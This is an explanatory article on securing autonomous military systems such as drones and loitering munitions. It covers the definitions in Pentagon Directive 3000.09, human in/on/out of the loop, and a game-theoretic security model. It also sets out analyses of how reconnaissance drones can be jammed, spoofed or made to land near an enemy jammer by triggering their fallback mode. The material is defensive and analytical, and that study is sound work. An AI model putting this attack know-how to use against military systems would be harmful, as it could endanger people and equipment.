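# Secure autonomy in military systems: protecting machines that act without a human in the loop

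## Autonomous military systems and the basic terms of security

An autonomous military system is a machine that, once activated, senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts without a human approving each action. Armed forces use such systems in the air, on land and at sea, in guns that protect ships and bases, and in software that defends computer networks. Many of these systems are unarmed. An enemy has good reason to blind, deceive or take over such a machine, so military engineers use the term *secure autonomy* for the aim of keeping it doing what its owners intend while an adversary works against it. The subject draws on robotics to explain how a machine chooses its actions and on computer security to explain how an outsider interferes with them.

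The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, noted that autonomy was not new to the department. It listed the conditions in which autonomy is useful: when decisions must be made quickly, data is large in volume or highly varied, coordination is complicated, the work is dangerous, the task requires long endurance, or communications are intermittent.

### A drone that loses its link

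A small, unarmed reconnaissance drone might be photographing a road beyond its own side's lines. An operator watches the video over a radio link and can redirect the drone at any moment. If the link drops, software aboard the drone has to control it without the operator, in a cycle that engineers commonly divide into sensing, estimating, deciding and acting.

Sensing comes first. A satellite navigation receiver supplies a position, inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, a barometer gives height, and the camera supplies images. The radio is also a sensor in a way, since it registers whether valid messages are still arriving. Every reading contains some error, and any of them can stop.

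Estimating turns the readings into a single best guess of where the drone is, how fast it is moving and how long its battery will last. A common method for position is the Kalman filter, which predicts and then corrects. From the last known position, speed and heading, the software computes where the drone should be now, $x_p$. It then takes the satellite reading, $z$, and shifts the prediction part of the way towards it. In one dimension:

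$$\hat{x} = x_p + K(z - x_p), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_z$ are the errors the engineers expect in the prediction and the reading. Suppose the drone's predicted position is 1,000 metres along the road, give or take 20, and the satellite reading is 1,030 metres, give or take 5. Then $K$ is 400/425, or about 0.94, and the estimate is 1,028 metres. The satellite reading gets nearly all the weight because its expected error is smaller. If the satellite signal disappears as well, only the prediction remains, and its error grows for as long as the drone flies.

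The drone decides by comparing the estimate with instructions that someone wrote beforehand. When no valid message has arrived for a set time, it might circle and wait, climb to regain the link, fly home immediately, finish its photographs before flying home, or land. A system's *fallback mode* is the behaviour it adopts when it detects a fault, an attack or a lost link. Every option has a drawback. For example, circling uses up the battery, flying home immediately abandons the task, and landing lets whoever reaches the drone first take it.

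In the acting step, the motors and control surfaces move, the drone turns, and the next sensor readings show the result. The software repeats the cycle many times a second to keep the drone level, and more slowly to steer it along a route. An error in one step carries into the steps after it. If the position estimate is two kilometres off, a sound rule for flying home will take the drone to the wrong place.

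A drone that loses contact with its operator might be programmed to fly home by a stored route after a set number of seconds. This behaviour is *automatic* because a fixed trigger produces a fixed response, and an engineer can write down in advance what the drone will do. If the software instead works out its own route to a goal the operator set, taking into account the remaining battery, the wind and the stretch of road still to photograph, the drone is *autonomous*. It selects among courses of action, and nobody has listed the outcome beforehand. The difference is a matter of degree, since a long enough set of fixed rules starts to look like choice. Much of the argument over whether a weapon is "really" autonomous depends on where the speaker draws this line.

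### In, on and out of the loop

People in the field also sort systems by the human's role in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, estimating, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each action. For example, software helps fly the Reaper, a large American aircraft whose crew sits on the ground, but a person decides whether to release a weapon.

With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires without an order for each target while the crew supervises. The mode exists because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond.

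With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop an attack in time. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, and it homes in on the emissions of enemy radars. It has existed since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. A person decides to launch it and over which area, but does not choose which radar it strikes.

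These labels describe how a system is operated more than its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop", and by some measures the drones could carry out a whole attack unaided. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The reconnaissance drone's operator is in or on the loop while the link holds and out of it when the link drops, although nothing aboard has changed. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cautions that the three terms are not universally agreed legal classifications, and that the real degree of control depends on the system's design, its use, and whether an operator can step in before the strike.

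### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Writers most often quote the definitions in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) first issued in November 2012. The current version dates from January 25, 2023, but may soon be replaced. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in national security. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the memorandum tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December 2026.

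The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This category includes *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon systems, which are designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

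The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop, and the remaining autonomous weapons to a human out of the loop. The match is useful but inexact, since a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, though nobody approves anything it does after launch. The Primer also notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A radar-homing weapon with thirty-year-old electronics can therefore count as autonomous, while a drone with modern image recognition may not.

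Much therefore depends on what it means for an operator to select a target. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they do, it is doubtful whether the commander who approved the formation as a target selected the tank that gets hit.

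American policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. The directive requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in a separate paper that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, analysed the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. It has since entered American targeting doctrine. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an April 2026 revision describes current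 practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

The directive's security and testing requirements apply only to weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as the reconnaissance drone, as well as cyber capabilities and mines. There is less guidance outside the United States. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Outlook India reported that states agreed on the basic elements of one in September.

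### The vocabulary of security

A *vulnerability* is a flaw or dependence that an adversary can use to make a system misbehave. A dependence can be a vulnerability even when nobody has made a mistake, as with the drone's reliance on satellite navigation. *Exploitation* is the use of a vulnerability to cause an effect that the system's owner does not want. Many vulnerabilities remain in working machines for years without anyone exploiting them, either because nobody has found them or because nobody has had a reason to use them.

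The *attack surface* is all the points where an adversary can influence the system. For the drone, it includes the radio, the satellite receiver, the ground station, the computer the crew uses to load the mission, and the companies that supply chips and code. It also includes the camera, because a camera over enemy territory takes in whatever the enemy has put on the ground. An office computer, by contrast, mostly receives data from people who have some permission to send it.

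*Jamming* drowns out a signal so that the receiver loses it. *Spoofing* sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. A drone's software can detect the loss of a jammed signal and switch to a fallback mode, but it may not detect spoofing. In the worked example above, a false satellite reading with the same expected error of 5 metres would pull the estimate 94 per cent of the way towards the false position, unless another check caught the discrepancy.

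Computer security specialists traditionally try to protect three properties of information. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the information. An enemy who intercepts the drone's video breaches it. *Integrity* means that the information is genuine and that no unauthorised person has altered it. Spoofing violates this property. *Availability* means that the information is there when the system needs it, and jamming takes it away. A bank or a ministry may worry most about confidentiality, but integrity and availability tend to matter more in a machine that moves, because losing either affects its physical behaviour within one pass of the cycle.

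The directive has no separate category for the results of an attack. Its definition of *failure* covers human error, malfunctions and coding errors as well as cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys (objects that imitate a target). This grouping makes sense for a commander, since a weapon that hits the wrong thing has failed whatever the cause. It is less useful to an engineer, because testing can estimate how often accidents happen, while an adversary looks for the one condition that nobody tested and brings it about on purpose.

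### How much autonomy is in the field in late 2026

Drones dominate the war in Ukraine, and people fly most of them. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* attributes up to 90 per cent of Russian casualties to drones, while a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate of about 70 per cent. The Week describes the front as a zone some 20 miles deep, full of remotely piloted craft, and says weapons that hunt for targets by themselves are still to come. Russian forces also fly drones on miles of thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. This has been one of the more successful answers to jamming, and it keeps the pilot in the loop instead of relying on autonomy.

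Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, also thinks the technology for flying drones with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise, Defense Daily reported. She described the work on AI as part of the two sides' race over radio communications. Her view is an expert's assessment, not a measurement, but it fits the general picture, in which autonomy has developed piecemeal. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths and prioritise targets by onboard vision after losing the radio signal.

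Nearly all reports of weapons that choose their own targets are open to dispute. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2, but the Kargu-2's manufacturer rejects the label. Ukrainian intelligence has called the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. The most discussed case is a Russian strike that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, which *Outlook India* dates to July 6, 2026 and *The Week* to August. *The Week* describes the drone as "fully guided by AI". *Outlook India*, relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone to the gas station, and that software investigators recovered from the wreckage then appeared to pick out a specific object, probably propane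 tanks. Under the directive's terms, the weapon was semi-autonomous with sophisticated terminal guidance if the operators chose the gas station as the target, but autonomous if they chose only the neighbourhood and the software chose what to hit. The wreckage alone can hardly establish what the operators chose.

The US Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, and that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing any. The first statement presumably refers to weapons that can recognise many kinds of target, since it would otherwise be odd given the Harpy's age. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Taken literally, the claim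 that a human is always in the loop for such decisions is hard to reconcile with defensive guns like the Phalanx, which the directive expressly allows for.

Plans for autonomous systems go well beyond what is in service. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the department is to have a path to the command by October 1, 2027, and the US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028. The command was still being set up on December 2, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the latest instructions for establishing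 it.

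## What "secure autonomy" means

No official body appears to define "secure autonomy". The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines "failure" and "unintended engagement" but not this phrase. Related terms are unsettled too. Just Security observes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and *Assured autonomy* (2023), an article by Purdue and US Army researchers, says that "assured autonomy" has no commonly accepted definition. Similar work is also done under other names. In *Security-Aware Autonomy*, a set of slides from Duke University, Pajic aims to add resilience at every level of a vehicle's control software. A 2025 call from the European Defence Fund, listed on a grants site as FASI's *Risk, robustness and resilience for autonomous vehicles in military operations*, covers much the same ground.

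The directive contains much of what a definition would need. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon functions as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. An autonomous weapon that has passed its senior review may need another if the countermeasures expected from the enemy change substantially. But these are separate requirements, and the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient.

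### How researchers use the idea

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Assured Autonomy*, which drew on workshops supported by the US National Science Foundation in 2019 and 2020, that a secure system will "behave as designed and implemented even when under attack". They explained that an autonomous machine needs unmodified sensor signals, unmodified commands to its motors, and a decision cycle that finishes on time. Its defences also have to share limited computing power and battery with everything else aboard. An attacker can interfere with any of these needs, and can disrupt timing without using false data. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, describe attacks that only delay the messages machines use to synchronise their clocks.

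Lancaster University's *Securing the “Operations” Environment* divides the attack surface by what the machine is doing. The *mission* surface is where the machine makes and carries out decisions. The *control* surface is where it adapts its movements to changing conditions while staying within safe bounds. The *communication* surface includes its networks and sensors. The paper rightly treats the three as interdependent. For example, a false satellite position enters through the communication surface, but the damage may appear in the mission surface, when a drone photographs the wrong road. The division helps an engineer look for attacks, but it doesn't specify what the machine must still do correctly after an attack succeeds.

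### The Caltech-JPL game

Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020) give "secure autonomy" a mathematical form in *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy*. They worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) under a NASA contract, and wanted to join two fields, autonomy and cyber-defence, that engineers had developed separately.

Ahmadi and colleagues begin with a threat model, an account of what an attacker might do. The model divides the machine into a cyber part (control logic, operating system, applications and the communication among them) and a physical part (sensors, motors and other hardware). Flooding the machine's network with traffic is a cyber attack, and shooting at the machine is a physical one. In a *cyber-physical* attack, the attacker uses a software flaw to affect the hardware, as when hackers take control of a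 car by injecting commands. In a *physical-cyber* attack, the attacker might disturb a motion sensor so that the software computes a false position and acts on it. The researchers concentrate on these last two kinds, which are harder to diagnose and generally are not stopped by defences built only for software or only for hardware.

They then describe the contest as a game between the attacker and the software that makes the machine's decisions. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state after each action. It uses probabilities because the same command does not always have the same result.

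Each player receives only observations, not the whole state, and must respond in the same way to any two histories that produce the same observations. The machine therefore cannot react to an attack that leaves no trace in its observations, and can only infer how likely an attack is.

The ideal strategy might depend on everything a player has ever observed, and finding it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it for every such game. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore give each player a fixed number of memory states. At every step, a strategy takes its current memory state and the latest observation, chooses an action (possibly at random) and updates its memory. Among the strategies of this kind, the machine should use

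$$\sigma_1^{*} = \arg\max_{\sigma_1}\; \min_{\sigma_2}\; \Pr(\varphi \mid \sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the machine's strategy, $\sigma_2$ is the attacker's, and $\varphi$ is the mission specification, a precise statement such as "eventually reach the goal and never hit an obstacle". The formula selects the machine strategy with the highest probability of meeting the specification when the attacker makes the most damaging reply to that strategy.

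In the paper's example, three robots find and fetch an object. A four-legged robot with a high-resolution camera locates the object, a robot called Flipper finds the obstacles with a laser scanner, and a wheeled Segway, which has no camera or scanner, retrieves the object. A central computer directs all three over wifi, and each can move in four directions. The attacker has two states, one for each of the surveying robots, and two actions. *TakeDown* stops a robot from moving in the next step and makes its observations unusable for planning, while *Wait* does nothing. Ahmadi and colleagues describe this as a planned experiment and report no results, including any probability of success.

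Suppose the attacker can disable one surveying robot for a whole run. The computer can choose between a fast plan that relies on Flipper's scans and a careful plan that also uses the other robot's camera to check for obstacles.

| Probability of success | Attacker disables the camera robot | Attacker disables Flipper | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful plan | 74% | 70% | 70% |

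If each attack were equally likely, the fast plan would be better, at 75 per cent against 72. But an attacker who knows the plan will disable Flipper, so the rule picks the careful plan.

The robots are guaranteed to succeed at least 70 per cent of the time, whatever the attacker does, provided that the model's probabilities are right, the attacker has no actions or memory beyond those in the model, and the solver has found the attacker's best reply. Ahmadi and colleagues intended to use heuristics and nonlinear programming, which can miss the most damaging reply and so report too high a figure. They also propose an easier calculation that replaces the probability of success with an expected cost of reaching the goal, in which later costs count for less, but a low expected cost is not the same as a high probability of success.

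The example also omits the kind of attack that motivates the paper. The introduction describes an attacker who uses false GPS coordinates to guide a vehicle wherever they want, but the attacker in the example can only freeze a robot. Ahmadi and colleagues call their formulation initial and abstract, and leave real injected attacks for later. The paper is therefore better evidence that the problem can be stated precisely than that it has been solved.

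### Protecting autonomous machines and automating protection

"Secure autonomy" can also refer to security measures that run without people. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023), a research agenda for the National Science Foundation, puts both meanings under one heading, which covers threats to autonomous cars, aircraft and robots as well as security mechanisms that configure, manage and repair themselves.

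*Cyber Autonomy* (2020) is about automatic defence. Its main example is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which the finalists' systems had to find, prove and fix software vulnerabilities in real time without human intervention. The winning system then competed against human hackers at the DEF CON conference and, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), finished last. That result is ten years old and is weak evidence about current systems. Military interest has continued. The British contractor QinetiQ runs a four-year programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, and its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) gives a shortage of human cyber operators as one reason for automating the work.

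A ministry's server that finds and repairs its own flaws overnight is an example of automated security, but it involves no drone or vehicle. A survey boat whose software nobody can alter after launch may be well protected, although nothing aboard makes decisions about security. Both readings apply when a machine is out of contact. The title of the European Defence Agency's *Cyber resilience a prerequisite for autonomous systems and vice versa* may allude to this overlap. Hamad and Steinhorst point out that a security team at a remote centre may need days or weeks to deal with an incident, and that the machine may have no connection to the centre at all. They therefore want part of the response to happen aboard and to be autonomous, not merely automatic.

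The definition below is about protecting autonomous machines. It also covers defensive software that decides by itself to block traffic or shut down a component, because that software is autonomous too and an enemy can try to mislead it.

### A working definition

The formulations above do not let an engineer decide whether a particular machine passes. The following working definition is a synthesis of them, and none of the sources states it in this form:

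*An autonomous system is secure if, over a stated period without human contact, the probability that its behaviour goes outside what its owners permit is no higher than a tolerated level, whatever a stated adversary does.*

In symbols, with $B$ for the permitted behaviour, $A$ for everything the stated adversary can do, $T$ for the period and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerated probability:

$$\max_{a \in A}\; \Pr(\text{behaviour leaves } B \text{ before } T \mid a) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

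For the reconnaissance drone, the permitted behaviour might be to stay within a corridor, send video only to its own side, and come down only on ground its own side holds. The adversary might be a unit near the front that can jam and spoof radio signals but has never had access to the drone's software. The period might be 30 minutes and the tolerated probability one flight in 1,000. Changing any of these can change whether the drone counts as secure. A drone that is secure for five minutes without a satellite fix may not be secure for an hour, because the error in its position estimate keeps growing. The drone may also fail against an enemy who has bribed a technician.

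The directive contains precedents for three parts of the definition. For permitted behaviour, it refers to the commander's intentions, and for a stated adversary, it ties approval to the countermeasures expected from the enemy. For the tolerated probability, it treats reducing failure as bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels", and explicitly not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. The period without human contact has the least support, since none of the formulations above mentions one. It belongs in the definition because the main reason Hamad and Steinhorst give for treating the security of autonomous systems as especially critical is that no person can intervene.

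The working definition covers only the limits, while the Caltech-JPL objective from Ahmadi and colleagues puts the limits and the mission into a single specification (never hit an obstacle, eventually reach the goal). A drone that never takes off would satisfy the working definition, so a buyer has to specify mission success separately. However, a combined success rate doesn't distinguish between types of failure. If the robots succeed in 70 per cent of runs, the other 30 per cent might be harmless returns to base or collisions, and an owner would want to know which.

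### Safety, robustness, resilience, trust and assurance

*Safety* is about harm, whatever the cause. A drone that falls on a house because its battery failed is unsafe, even though no adversary was involved. An enemy who copies the drone's video breaches its security without directly hurting anyone. Hamad and Steinhorst stress that in machines that move among people, a security problem can immediately become a safety problem, but they criticise risk assessments that concentrate on safety and miss attacks with other effects. The Caltech group's earlier experiments in the same laboratory dealt with what the group called "safe autonomy", with no attacker present.

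A *robust* system keeps working when conditions vary. The Purdue article describes robust control as a way to keep a system within expected bounds despite disturbances and uncertain parameters. But an adversary can produce the worst disturbance on every flight, so a robustness figure averaged over ordinary conditions may greatly overstate how secure the system is.

*Resilience* usually includes recovery. For Ahmadi and colleagues, a resilient system detects an attack, diagnoses the cause and corrects it while still achieving its goals. This is more than the working definition requires, because a machine that safely abandons its goals can be secure without being resilient.

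*Trust* is an attitude people have. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) uses the word this way, and reports that public opposition to autonomous systems falls significantly when the systems are presented in context rather than in terms of life-or-death decisions. Changing the description doesn't make the systems more secure. Engineers also use the word for machines that accept data from one another, and Hamad and Steinhorst warn that this kind of trust is often itself a vulnerability.

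*Assured autonomy* is the most closely related term. Assurance is evidence that a system has certain properties, which may or may not include security. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes a programme that aimed for continual assurance of "safety and functional correctness", first at design time and then during operation as the system and its surroundings change. That definition does not mention an adversary. Topcu and colleagues, however, consider security necessary for assured autonomy. They add that an assurance argument holds only for its intended context, including the assumed threats. A machine might be secure even if no one can show that it is, but a commander could hardly rely on it.

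### Four test cases

Suppose first that the enemy jams the reconnaissance drone's radio, and the drone flies home without its photographs. The drone is secure under the working definition if its owners permit it to return, even though the enemy has exploited its dependence on the radio. The definition allows exploitation as long as the effect stays within limits the owner has accepted. Under the Caltech-JPL objective, the flight would count as a failure if the specification included the photographs. Both judgments are useful, because an army whose drones all turn back at the first sign of jamming has a secure fleet that cannot do its job.

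An armed drone might attack an inflatable tank even though its software is intact, every component works to specification and nobody has broken into it. The drone would have behaved as designed. But the directive lists decoys among the causes of failure, and the commander presumably did not intend to attack an inflatable tank. Under the working definition, the result depends on how the owners describe the permitted behaviour. If they permit attacks on "objects that the image software classifies as tanks", they permit the attack on the decoy, and also an attack on anything else that can fool the software. The owners therefore have to describe permitted behaviour by what is actually there, not by what the sensors report. They may also want a separate tolerance for each kind of error, since wasting a missile on a decoy is far less serious than hitting a bus.

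An enemy who steals an operator's credentials poses a different problem. The enemy's order to fly to a new area arrives in the correct format with a valid digital signature, and the drone obeys, as it should obey any such order. The owners may often permit flights to that area, but they did not permit this one. A credential is only evidence of their permission, and here the evidence is misleading. The flight is therefore a violation, though the drone may have no way to recognise it. Whether the drone counts as secure depends on the stated adversary. If the owners assumed an enemy without credentials, the drone may still meet its requirement, but the requirement was too weak. Hamad and Steinhorst make the related point that, among cooperating machines, secure communication guarantees that a message is authentic and unaltered but does not prevent a legitimate participant from deceiving the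 others. In this case, the attack comes through the link to a human, so a drone that accepted no orders after launch would be immune to it.

In the last case, the enemy triggers a fallback mode on purpose. Suppose the drone lands when it loses its link. The designers calculated that links fail by chance on one flight in 200, and that one in ten of those failures would happen over enemy ground. They therefore expected to lose one drone in 2,000 flights, which is within the tolerance of one in 1,000. The enemy then sets up a jammer on ground it holds, and almost every drone that passes lands beside it, so the estimate based on chance failures no longer applies.

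This is *subversion*, the turning of a system to the adversary's purpose by exploiting its own rules and flaws. Under the working definition, it counts as a security failure only if the owners define permitted behaviour by its outcome. "Land when the link drops" would allow the capture, while "land only on ground our side holds" would not. Under the second rule the drone fails the test, because the definition lets the adversary do anything within its stated means, including jamming at the worst possible moment, which makes the probability of a violation close to one.

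### When the design itself is exploitable

In the cases of the decoy, the stolen credentials and the triggered landing, the machine does what its designers built it to do, so behaving "as designed" is not enough for security. Adding "and implemented" makes the formulation weaker still, taken literally, because a program with a flaw that lets a malformed message run an attacker's code is behaving exactly as someone implemented it. Topcu and colleagues surely did not mean to count that as security, since their examples include Stuxnet, which corrupted software at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant, and an attack that took control of a car. Elsewhere they write of systems behaving "as intended", which is closer to what an owner wants. The directive's definition of failure covers both, because a weapon fails if it cannot perform "as intended or designed".

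The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* recounts that in July 2024, after a flight in an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter, then Army Secretary Christine Wormuth asked how to protect such machines from being hacked and "used against us". An enemy who understands a machine's rules may be able to turn it against its owner without hacking it.

There is still a good argument for keeping "as designed", because engineers can test a program against a written design and sometimes prove mathematically that it conforms, which they can't do with an unwritten intention. Conformity also rules out a large class of attacks, including those like Stuxnet. It therefore makes sense to require conformity and then examine the design separately, assuming the enemy knows the design. The Caltech-JPL formula includes this assumption, because the attacker chooses the most damaging response to the machine's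 actual strategy.

This conflicts with predictability, which engineers also want. Topcu and colleagues note that it is easier to trace the cause of a failure if a system always does the same thing in the same state, and DARPA lists predictable behaviour among the needs of military applications. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writing of automated software defences, observes that predictability is what an attacker wants. A drone that always flies home by the same route is easy to certify but also easy to ambush. The Caltech-JPL strategies can choose at random, and a drone could likewise pick one of several routes. That would make it harder for its own side's air defences to know where to expect it, and for investigators to reconstruct what went wrong. One compromise is to vary the route but fix a boundary that no route may cross, so that the enemy cannot predict the path and the owners can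 still test the boundary.

Under the working definition, owners must still decide what to permit, which is the hardest part of the problem. If they forget to rule out landing beside an enemy jammer, a drone that lands there still meets the definition. The European Defence Agency wants commanders to decide in advance how much autonomy they will accept and to be able to change it during an operation. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive such a change, so the owners cannot correct an omission until the drone is back in contact.

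## What changes when no human is in the loop

Owners who cannot correct their own omissions while a drone is out of contact cannot undo an enemy's tampering either, and this is the basis of the argument that autonomy makes exploitation worse. The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Every complex weapon has vulnerabilities.
2. When nobody is in contact with a weapon, an attack on it goes unnoticed for longer.
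3. A compromised weapon keeps acting until something stops it, so a late discovery means more damage.
4. Weapons of one type share the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them.
5. An attack on autonomous weapons therefore does more harm than the same attack on weapons under human control.

Most of the reasoning comes from two papers. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the ways autonomous weapons are open to cyberattack. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, examines how much damage a failing weapon can do before a person stops it.

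### Flaws in weapons of every kind

Scharre cites studies that put the software industry's average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The American F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but a single harmful one may be enough for an attacker. Vignard cites a 2014 review of US weapons, after which Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, concluded that nearly all the systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack.

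These findings concern weapons in general, so they are not in themselves an argument against autonomy. Autonomy adds to the problem because it requires more code and often *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Vignard wrote in 2017 that there was no way to verify that a system based on neural networks would perform as requested.

Scharre makes the narrower claim that a complex machine may well behave predictably in most conditions, but engineers cannot check all of them. In one of his examples, all the onboard computer systems of eight crewed F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, because testing had not revealed how the software would react. An adversary who learned of such a condition before the owners did could deliberately expose a machine to it.

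### Attacks that nobody notices

Vignard asks how operators would know that nobody had compromised a weapon operating where communications don't work. Flaws can stay hidden for a long time even in machines that people use every day. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. Vignard also quotes an estimate DARPA published in 2016 that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and repairs them. Tools now find flaws much faster, but finding a flaw quickly helps the owners only if they can get the repair to the machine.

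Vignard adds that a long deployment gives an enemy more time to find and exploit a flaw, and that the owners may be unable to repair the machine remotely, recall it or shut it down. How much this matters depends on the machine. The Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, flies for about two and a half hours, so an enemy would almost certainly have to prepare an attack on its software before launch. An underwater vehicle on patrol for several weeks gives an enemy more of a chance to attack during the mission, especially if it surfaces occasionally to exchange messages.

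An attack can also go unnoticed while someone is watching. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human" and that no one had previously imagined as a strategy. Vignard worries that operators who get used to clever surprises from their machines lose one of the signs that something is wrong. A strange manoeuvre might be a good idea, a malfunction or the work of an enemy. The problem affects systems with a human on the loop as much as those with a human out of the loop. It is less serious for a machine with a narrow task. If a reconnaissance drone's only job is to fly along a corridor, leaving the corridor is a clear warning.

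People also reject some false orders that a machine would carry out. Scharre observes that a soldier who hears "attack friendly forces" over the radio will probably take it for an enemy trick, and will question target coordinates that match his own base. Designers can program a drone to refuse the coordinates of its own bases, but they can't do the same for every absurd order because they would have to anticipate each one.

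### Damage before correction

Scharre defines *damage potential* as the damage a failing system could do before a human operator could correct it. It depends on the weapon's inherent hazard, speed of engagement, ammunition and reach, and on the delay before correction. He compares four weapons that attack radars. All could carry the same seeker, the device that finds the target, so all could make the same mistake.

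| Weapon | Time in the air | What a person approves | If it takes friendly radars for enemy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | About 4.5 minutes | Each launch, at a known or likely radar | It may hit one wrong target near the aim point, and the crew stops firing |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours | Each launch, over a wide area | Each one may hit a wrong target, and the crew may be unable to recall those in flight |
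| Drone that asks first (hypothetical) | Many hours | Each target | One missile may go astray before the operator refuses further strikes |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | The patrol | It may attack wrong targets until its ammunition runs out |

The comparison is persuasive because the two drones have the same chance of misreading a given radar, and the second does more damage only because nobody checks its conclusions. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 with people in the loop. Scharre does not claim that people prevent mistakes, but he thinks the crews kept the two incidents from turning into many by regaining control of the weapon afterwards.

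A compromised weapon can be a nuisance to its owners without firing. Scharre cites the UNIDIR researcher John Borrie, who compared an armed machine that no longer responds to commands to a mad guard dog. Its own side has to keep away from it, as if it were an accidental minefield that could move.

### One flaw in a whole fleet

Both papers warn that a flaw in shared software affects every weapon that runs it. Scharre contrasts this with people, who differ enough that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. Remotely piloted drones also share software, and an attacker might disable them all through one flaw. But if the flaw made them fly towards the wrong targets, each drone's pilot might notice and try to stop it, unless the attack also locked the pilots out.

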